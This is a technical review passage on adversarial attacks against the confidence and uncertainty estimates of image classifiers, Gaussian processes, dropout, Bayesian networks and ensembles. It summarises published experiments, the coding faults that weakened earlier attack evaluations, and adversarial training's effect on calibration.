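#### Fitting noisy data exactly

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, show that robustness can also depend on when training stops. They study regression, and measure the average squared error when an attacker may move each test input by a distance of up to r. For n training examples with d features, and a true function of smoothness s, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

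r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

up to a constant factor. Very wide networks reach this rate if training stops at the right time.

If training continues until the model fits noisy data almost exactly, the error is instead at least a constant times log(nrᵈ). Roughly nrᵈ training points lie within the attacker's reach, and the model reproduces the noise at each one, so the attacker can move the input to the point with the largest noise. The largest of N Gaussian noise values grows like √(2 log N), so with N roughly nrᵈ, the squared error grows like log(nrᵈ).

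This exact fit is also the mean of a Gaussian process that uses the NTK as its kernel and assumes no noise. Its latent variance is zero at every training point, including those with the worst errors. An attacker who moves an input to one of those gets a large error with no sign of uncertainty. Adding the correct noise term smooths the mean, much as early stopping does, and leaves some variance at the training points.

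The theorem matters most when there are few features. With r = 0.1 and 784 pixels, nrᵈ exceeds 1 only with more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. In experiments with one, five and ten features, Hou and colleagues found that the error under attack first fell during training and then rose. It rose steeply with one feature and levelled off above its minimum with five and ten.

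## How the confidence of neural networks holds up under attack

Most neural networks in use are finite, with every layer trained by gradient descent. Such a network has no latent variance. Its usual measure of certainty is the softmax probability of the chosen class, which can be high even when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

The network's last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of features. The softmax depends only on the differences between these scores. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.73, and differences of 2, 4 and 8 give it 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. If an input changes so that its features all grow by the same factor, the differences grow too, and the network's confidence rises even if no training examples are nearby.

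Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network becomes highly confident far from its training data in almost every direction. The network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, one class's score grows fastest and its probability approaches 1, unless two classes' scores have exactly the same slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the differences between them still grow without limit.

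For RBF networks, Hein and colleagues prove the opposite. Suppose there are K classes, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class has a probability within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ 2ℓ² log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

With ten classes, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 3.7 lengthscales is enough. The latent mean of an RBF Gaussian process is the same kind of weighted sum, so that model also returns to its prior far from the data.

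Putting a probability distribution over the last layer's weights only partly corrects the network's overconfidence. Suppose the score at distance r has mean rm and standard deviation rs. The probit formula gives a confidence of Φ(rm / √(1 + r²s²)), which approaches Φ(m/s) as r grows. If m is twice s, the confidence levels off at 0.98 instead of falling to one half.

Pixel values have a limited range, so an image can only move so far from the data. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until an ordinary network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The typical scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

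### Distant inputs and attacked inputs

Noise images lie far from the training data, while adversarial examples start from ordinary images and stay close to them. Hein and colleagues' remedy for noise shows that the two problems have little in common. They made half of each training batch noise, searched near each noise image for the version on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to give every class the same probability on that version. They tested the retrained network on attacked noise and on ordinary adversarial examples. The detection score measures how well low confidence separates adversarial examples from clean images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

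| Training data | Network | Confidence on attacked noise | Confidence on adversarial examples | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| MNIST | Retrained | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SVHN | Retrained | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
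| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

A score near zero means the ordinary network was almost always more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. Retraining nearly solved the noise problem on all four data sets. It also helped with adversarial examples, which surprised Hein and colleagues, but on CIFAR-10 it only raised detection to the level of guessing. The attacks were quite large, at 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 0.1 for the others.

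A Gaussian process returns to its prior far from the data, but its variance hardly changes when the input moves only a short distance. The contrast between Gaussian processes and ReLU networks is therefore of little help in understanding attacks.

### Dropout

A dropout network measures uncertainty by repeating a prediction with different parts of the network switched off. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) compared two measures of this uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mutual information described earlier, which is high when the individual predictions are confident but disagree.

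In one experiment, pairs of MNIST digits were blended in two ways. Overlaying the pixels produced images unlike any digit, while a generative network produced plausible digits of ambiguous class. Entropy rose for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the overlaid pixels. Mutual information should therefore raise fewer false alarms than entropy on images that are ambiguous but similar to the training data.

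Mutual information has a weakness under attack, because it can never exceed the entropy of the prediction. If an attack makes a two-class network 99% confident, the mutual information can be at most 0.056 nats, compared with 0.69 nats when the network is maximally uncertain. An attacker who seeks only high confidence therefore also keeps the mutual information low. Latent variance in a Gaussian process is not limited by the entropy, so an attacker who wants to pass a check on it has to control it separately, as the HCLU attack does.

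Smith and Gal then tested a large network on photographs of cats and dogs. They used 20 dropout samples per image and mixed the adversarial examples with clean images and noisy ones. These are the results for the smaller of their two attack sizes:

| Attack | Labels changed, dropout off | Labels changed, dropout on | Detection by entropy | Detection by mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
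| One step | 52% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Many steps | 76% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Many steps with momentum | 74% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

In this test, the attacks changed more labels with dropout on, although Smith and Gal conclude that dropout makes networks harder to attack. Some of the difference may come from the dropout network's lower accuracy on clean images. The encouraging result was the score of 0.73 for mutual information.

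That score did not survive a check of the code. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three faults:

- The program processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches and normalised each batch by its own statistics, so the detector could pick up differences between the batches.
- It cut the noisy images' pixel values to a range of 0 to 1 when the scale ran to 255. This destroyed most of the content and gave those images very low uncertainty.
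- It applied the softmax twice during the attack, which weakened it.

The second fault alone could produce a score close to the published one. If half of the harmless images were noisy and always had lower uncertainty than the attacked images, and the detector performed at chance on the rest, the overall score would be 0.75. After Feng and colleagues corrected the faults, detection was no better than chance. A stronger attack cut the network's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector. Feng and colleagues did not re-run Gal and Smith's related test on cats and dogs, so it is unclear whether the faults affected those scores.

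The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 was one of the harder of their ten targets. Detectors that were neural networks gave much less protection. Two of these caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker did not know about the detectors. When Carlini and Wagner took the detectors into account, their attacks always succeeded, and the average L2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other.

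### The case for Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks whose weights come from a posterior distribution. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that the averaging itself should stop attacks that follow the gradient. Their argument assumes unlimited data, a very large network, and a prior that favours no particular weights:

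1. Realistic inputs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A network that fits perfectly has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so the loss has no slope along it.
2. The loss can still have a slope in directions that leave the surface, and an attacker can follow it.
3. For each network with such a slope, there is another that fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope.
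4. The posterior gives both networks the same weight, so the slopes cancel in the average.

The third and fourth steps leave a gap, since the existence of an opposite network does not guarantee that all the slopes cancel. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) closes this gap by proving the result for Gaussian processes and then extending it to infinitely wide Bayesian networks. The proof assumes that realistic inputs lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin.

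The proof for an RBF kernel is short. The slope of the latent mean in a direction u is

(1/ℓ²) Σⱼ αⱼ u·(xⱼ − x) k(x, xⱼ)

If the input x and all the training inputs xⱼ lie in the subspace and u is perpendicular to it, every u·(xⱼ − x) is zero, so the slope is zero.

With an RBF kernel, one can also calculate the effect of a step of any size. Moving a distance t away from the subspace multiplies the kernel values between the input and the training data by g = exp(−t²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the lengthscale. A latent mean m becomes gm, and a latent variance v becomes s² − g²(s² − v), where s² is the prior variance. The mean moves towards zero but never changes sign, and the variance rises. With a prior variance of 1 and an initial variance of 0.02, moving half a lengthscale raises the variance to 0.24.

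The 2017 researchers had hoped for this situation, which arises, for example, when an attacker brightens a corner pixel that is black in every training image. But an attacker doesn't have to leave the subspace, and the label in the two-point example changes entirely within it.

Bortolussi and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and an ordinary neural network on a small regression task whose data lay on a line in a plane. The average slope perpendicular to the line was zero for the Gaussian process. With 512 hidden units, it was 0.013 for a Bayesian neural network and 0.123 for an ordinary one. The slopes along the line were much larger, at 1.2 and 1.5. They stress that the perpendicular slopes cancel only on average, and that the individual networks can still have steep slopes.

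The two papers also report attacks on image classifiers. In the 2020 tests on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a Bayesian network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed 96% accurate under a one-step attack and 97% accurate under a many-step attack. Random changes of the same size reduced its accuracy to 85%. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. But an attack can also do less damage than random noise because the program is computing the gradients badly.

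In 2022, the many-step attack failed on 86% of MNIST images against the Monte Carlo network, 51% against a variational one and 33% against an ordinary one. An attack that estimates gradients by querying the model was also less effective against the Bayesian networks. But this attack is weak when a network is so certain that small changes to an image don't register in its output, because the estimated gradient is then also close to zero.

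Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, also reported a large gain in robustness, but for attacks transferred from an ordinary network. This leaves open what would happen if the attacker used the Bayesian network's own gradients. They found that random weights in the classifier were enough, with an ordinary network computing the features, a design that resembles the hybrids in the previous section.

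### The reply in *Attacking Bayes*

Feng and colleagues found that the code from both papers weakened the attacks. It averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction. Many of the individual gradients were exactly zero because the scores were so large that the computer rounded the probabilities. The code also applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns complete certainty into a probability of 0.23, which distorts the loss that the attack tries to raise.

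After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues attacked networks of the same type on MNIST. The many-step attack left the Monte Carlo network with an accuracy of 2.2% and the variational one with 0.07%. They compare these results with the 97% and 93.8% in the 2020 paper, but they allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel instead of 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the corrections. The comparison is fairer for another Bayesian method whose code had similar faults, because the size of the attack stayed the same. The faulty code gave 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and they put the correct figure at around 6%.

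They also trained their own networks by four methods, including the newer function-space variational inference. To test how well uncertainty detects attacks, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score about 87.5, a random one 50 and the worst possible 12.5. The label attack ignores uncertainty. The two-stage attack changes the predicted label in 40 steps, then uses another 40 to lower the uncertainty within the same size limit.

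| Data | Method | Accuracy under label attack | Detection, one-step attack | Detection, label attack | Detection, two-stage attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 0.5% | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space | 0.6% | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Monte Carlo | 6.7% | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 5.4% | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
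| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 4.2% | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 5.2% | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Ordinary networks had accuracies of 1.1%, 8.0% and 4.7% on the three data sets, so Bayesian averaging did not protect against label changes. Tests with smaller changes to the inputs also showed no significant difference. Detection worked well against the one-step attack, which explains why earlier researchers who used only weak attacks were optimistic. After the many-step attack, wrong answers usually had lower uncertainty than correct ones, even when the attack did not target uncertainty.

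Monte Carlo scored 60 on MNIST under the two-stage attack, which is still better than guessing, so Feng and colleagues go too far in describing this as a failure of every method. On both data sets where they tried it, Monte Carlo gave better warnings than the faster approximations, which fits the earlier results on the concentric spheres. But the advantage was too small to make its warnings dependable, and the network had only about 100,000 weights because the method is too slow for large networks.

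The alarm was also easy to fool with unfamiliar images. Feng and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with clothing images and attacked only the clothing, to make the network less uncertain about it. The detection score fell from 84 to 47 for Monte Carlo and from 84 to 15 for the function-space method. The network was now less uncertain about the attacked clothing than about the real digits, so a system using this alarm would have rejected the digits first.

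### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. It can detect an attack if the altered input fools some members but not others. But an attacker can target the averaged prediction, and adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks, so the members may all make the same mistake.

How the ensemble members differ also matters. Carbone and colleagues suggest that the bootstrap ensemble did poorly on the concentric spheres because resampling the data makes the members disagree along the data surface, while the slopes that help the attacker point away from it. Combining several dropout networks improved the uncertainty estimates, but only to a limited extent, in both Smith and Gal's tests and Gal and Smith's.

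Those tests did not include an attack on the ensemble's uncertainty. Feng and colleagues report that Zeng and colleagues successfully attacked the uncertainty of deep ensembles in the same study in which they attacked SNGP and DUE. There is less evidence on ensembles than on dropout or Bayesian networks, but it gives no reason to expect ensembles to withstand an informed attacker.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

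An attacker may want to change only the uncertainty. If a hospital sends scans with uncertain predictions to a doctor, an attacker could overwhelm the doctor by raising the uncertainty of every scan, or let mistakes through without review by lowering it. Galil and El-Yaniv's 2021 attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, but keeps the predicted class fixed, so a user who looks only at the labels would notice nothing. The attacker has to know the correct answer for each input to decide whether to raise or lower confidence.

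*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues) instead measures the range of uncertainty that an attacker can reach. The attack finds the lower end by pushing the probability of the predicted class towards 1, and the upper end by pushing all the classes towards equal probability. Neither search requires the correct label. The difference in entropy between the two ends is the "uncertainty span", and a large span means that the attacker has a lot of control over the uncertainty.

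Two-class Gaussian processes are vulnerable to the same attacks. In the two-point example with targets of +3 and −3, the confidence at an input of 0.3 is 0.90. Moving the input by 0.2 in one direction raises the confidence to 0.99, and moving it almost as far in the other direction lowers the confidence to nearly 0.5. The label stays the same, and the variance never exceeds 0.03. A separate check for high variance would probably miss both attacks, because they change the confidence almost entirely through the latent mean.

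### Adversarial training and underconfidence

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a network while it learns and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Feng and colleagues regard it as the only defence that has remained robust in practice over time. Ledda and colleagues show why it also tends to make networks underconfident.

Suppose that an input belongs to class A with probability z, and that an attack can shift the network's probability for either class by β, where β is less than one half. If the network gives class A a probability of p on the clean input, the average loss under attack is

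−z log(p − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − p − β)

The loss is lowest at p = z − β(2z − 1). When z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the best value is 0.74, compared with 0.9 under ordinary training. With the same β, the best prediction for a class that is certain is only 0.8. With two classes, any β other than 0 pulls the prediction towards one half, unless z is already one half.

Ledda and colleagues argue that this narrows the uncertainty span from both ends. A network that resists label changes is hard to push to the boundary, where entropy is highest. Its entropy also starts higher, so an attacker who wants false certainty must lower it further. The second part is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof, because a high starting entropy doesn't determine how steeply it can fall. They tested 23 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 150 attack steps, and report that the experiments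 support the theory. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, which removes uncertainty about the function itself, so it doesn't cover anything like latent variance.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that an attack aimed at entropy exploited weaknesses in an adversarially trained model's calibration. The model performed worse overall, despite its resistance to standard attacks. A model that resists changes to its predicted labels may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks on its uncertainty.

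*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with a 100-step attack. Accuracy fell from 85% to 54%, and the score for telling wrong answers from right ones by their uncertainty fell from 0.87 to 0.78. A score of 0.78 means that in about 22% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one looks more certain. The ordinary networks in Hein and colleagues' tests scored much worse, but those tests used larger attacks and measured how well attacked images could be separated from clean ones.

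### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments repeat the hopeful finding of 2017. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty rose sharply under standard attacks on a classifier of celebrity photographs, and recommends it as a reliable way to flag unusual inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) shows a similar rise on images of landmines and other explosives. Both used attacks designed to change the label, so their results don't show what would happen if the attacker also tried to keep the uncertainty low. The attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) successfully targeted the uncertainty itself.

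Even an attack on a model's predicted label can lower its uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacked CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, on 16 data sets. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. On most of the data sets, the model became less accurate but more certain, as measured by entropy. A form of adversarial training that also controls the model's uncertainty reduced this effect.

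Detection also depends heavily on the size of the attack. *USAD*, which compares sets of images, detected a many-step attack only 20% of the time at the smallest size tested, but 63% at twice that size and 96% at three times. Larger changes are easier to detect from neural network features, as they are from Gaussian process variance.

### Comparison with Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes with RBF kernels have a clear advantage on inputs far from the training data, where ReLU networks can become almost certain. Their latent variance is also a separate signal, which an attacker doesn't suppress just by raising the confidence. Because the mean and variance have explicit formulas, researchers can prove limits on an attack's effect for small problems. Most of the network results above rest instead on attacks that may have been too weak.

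These advantages matter much less when an attacker stays near the data and takes uncertainty into account. HCLU and the two-stage attack on Bayesian networks work similarly, and both produce wrong answers with low uncertainty. HCLU examples built on a Gaussian process also fooled a Bayesian network, often with high confidence. For both kinds of model, better inference made predictions or warnings more reliable but did not remove the weakness.

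It is harder to say which family fails sooner. Feng and colleagues' MNIST attacks could move an image by up to 8.4 in Euclidean distance, compared with averages of 4.8 and 6.9 for HCLU on digits, if the published HCLU figures are squared distances. The two sets of results also come from different tasks, one with ten classes and the other with two. A few studies do include both kinds of model, but each comparison has a serious limitation:

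| Study | Models | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues, HCLU | Gaussian process, Bayesian and ordinary networks | Optimised the attack only against the Gaussian process |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Hybrid and ordinary networks | Used default attack settings, which often failed on the hybrid |
| Waegemans | Infinitely wide and finite networks | Used only a one-step attack |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | Gaussian process, Bayesian and ordinary networks | Compared gradients on a small regression task |
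| Zeng and colleagues | SNGP, DUE and deep ensembles | Attacked unfamiliar images, not correctly classified ones |
| Yadav and colleagues | Kernel classifiers and neural networks | Measured labels but not uncertainty |

Feng and colleagues left Gaussian processes out of their experiments, noting that on images these models need a learned feature extractor and approximate inference, and still perform worse than neural networks. A comparison on small images would avoid much of that difficulty. It could run the two-stage attack against a Gaussian process, a Monte Carlo network and an ordinary network, with the same size limits and the same false-alarm rate on clean images. The attack would need several starting points and a version that doesn't use gradients, because flat predictions can make any of the three models look safer than it is.
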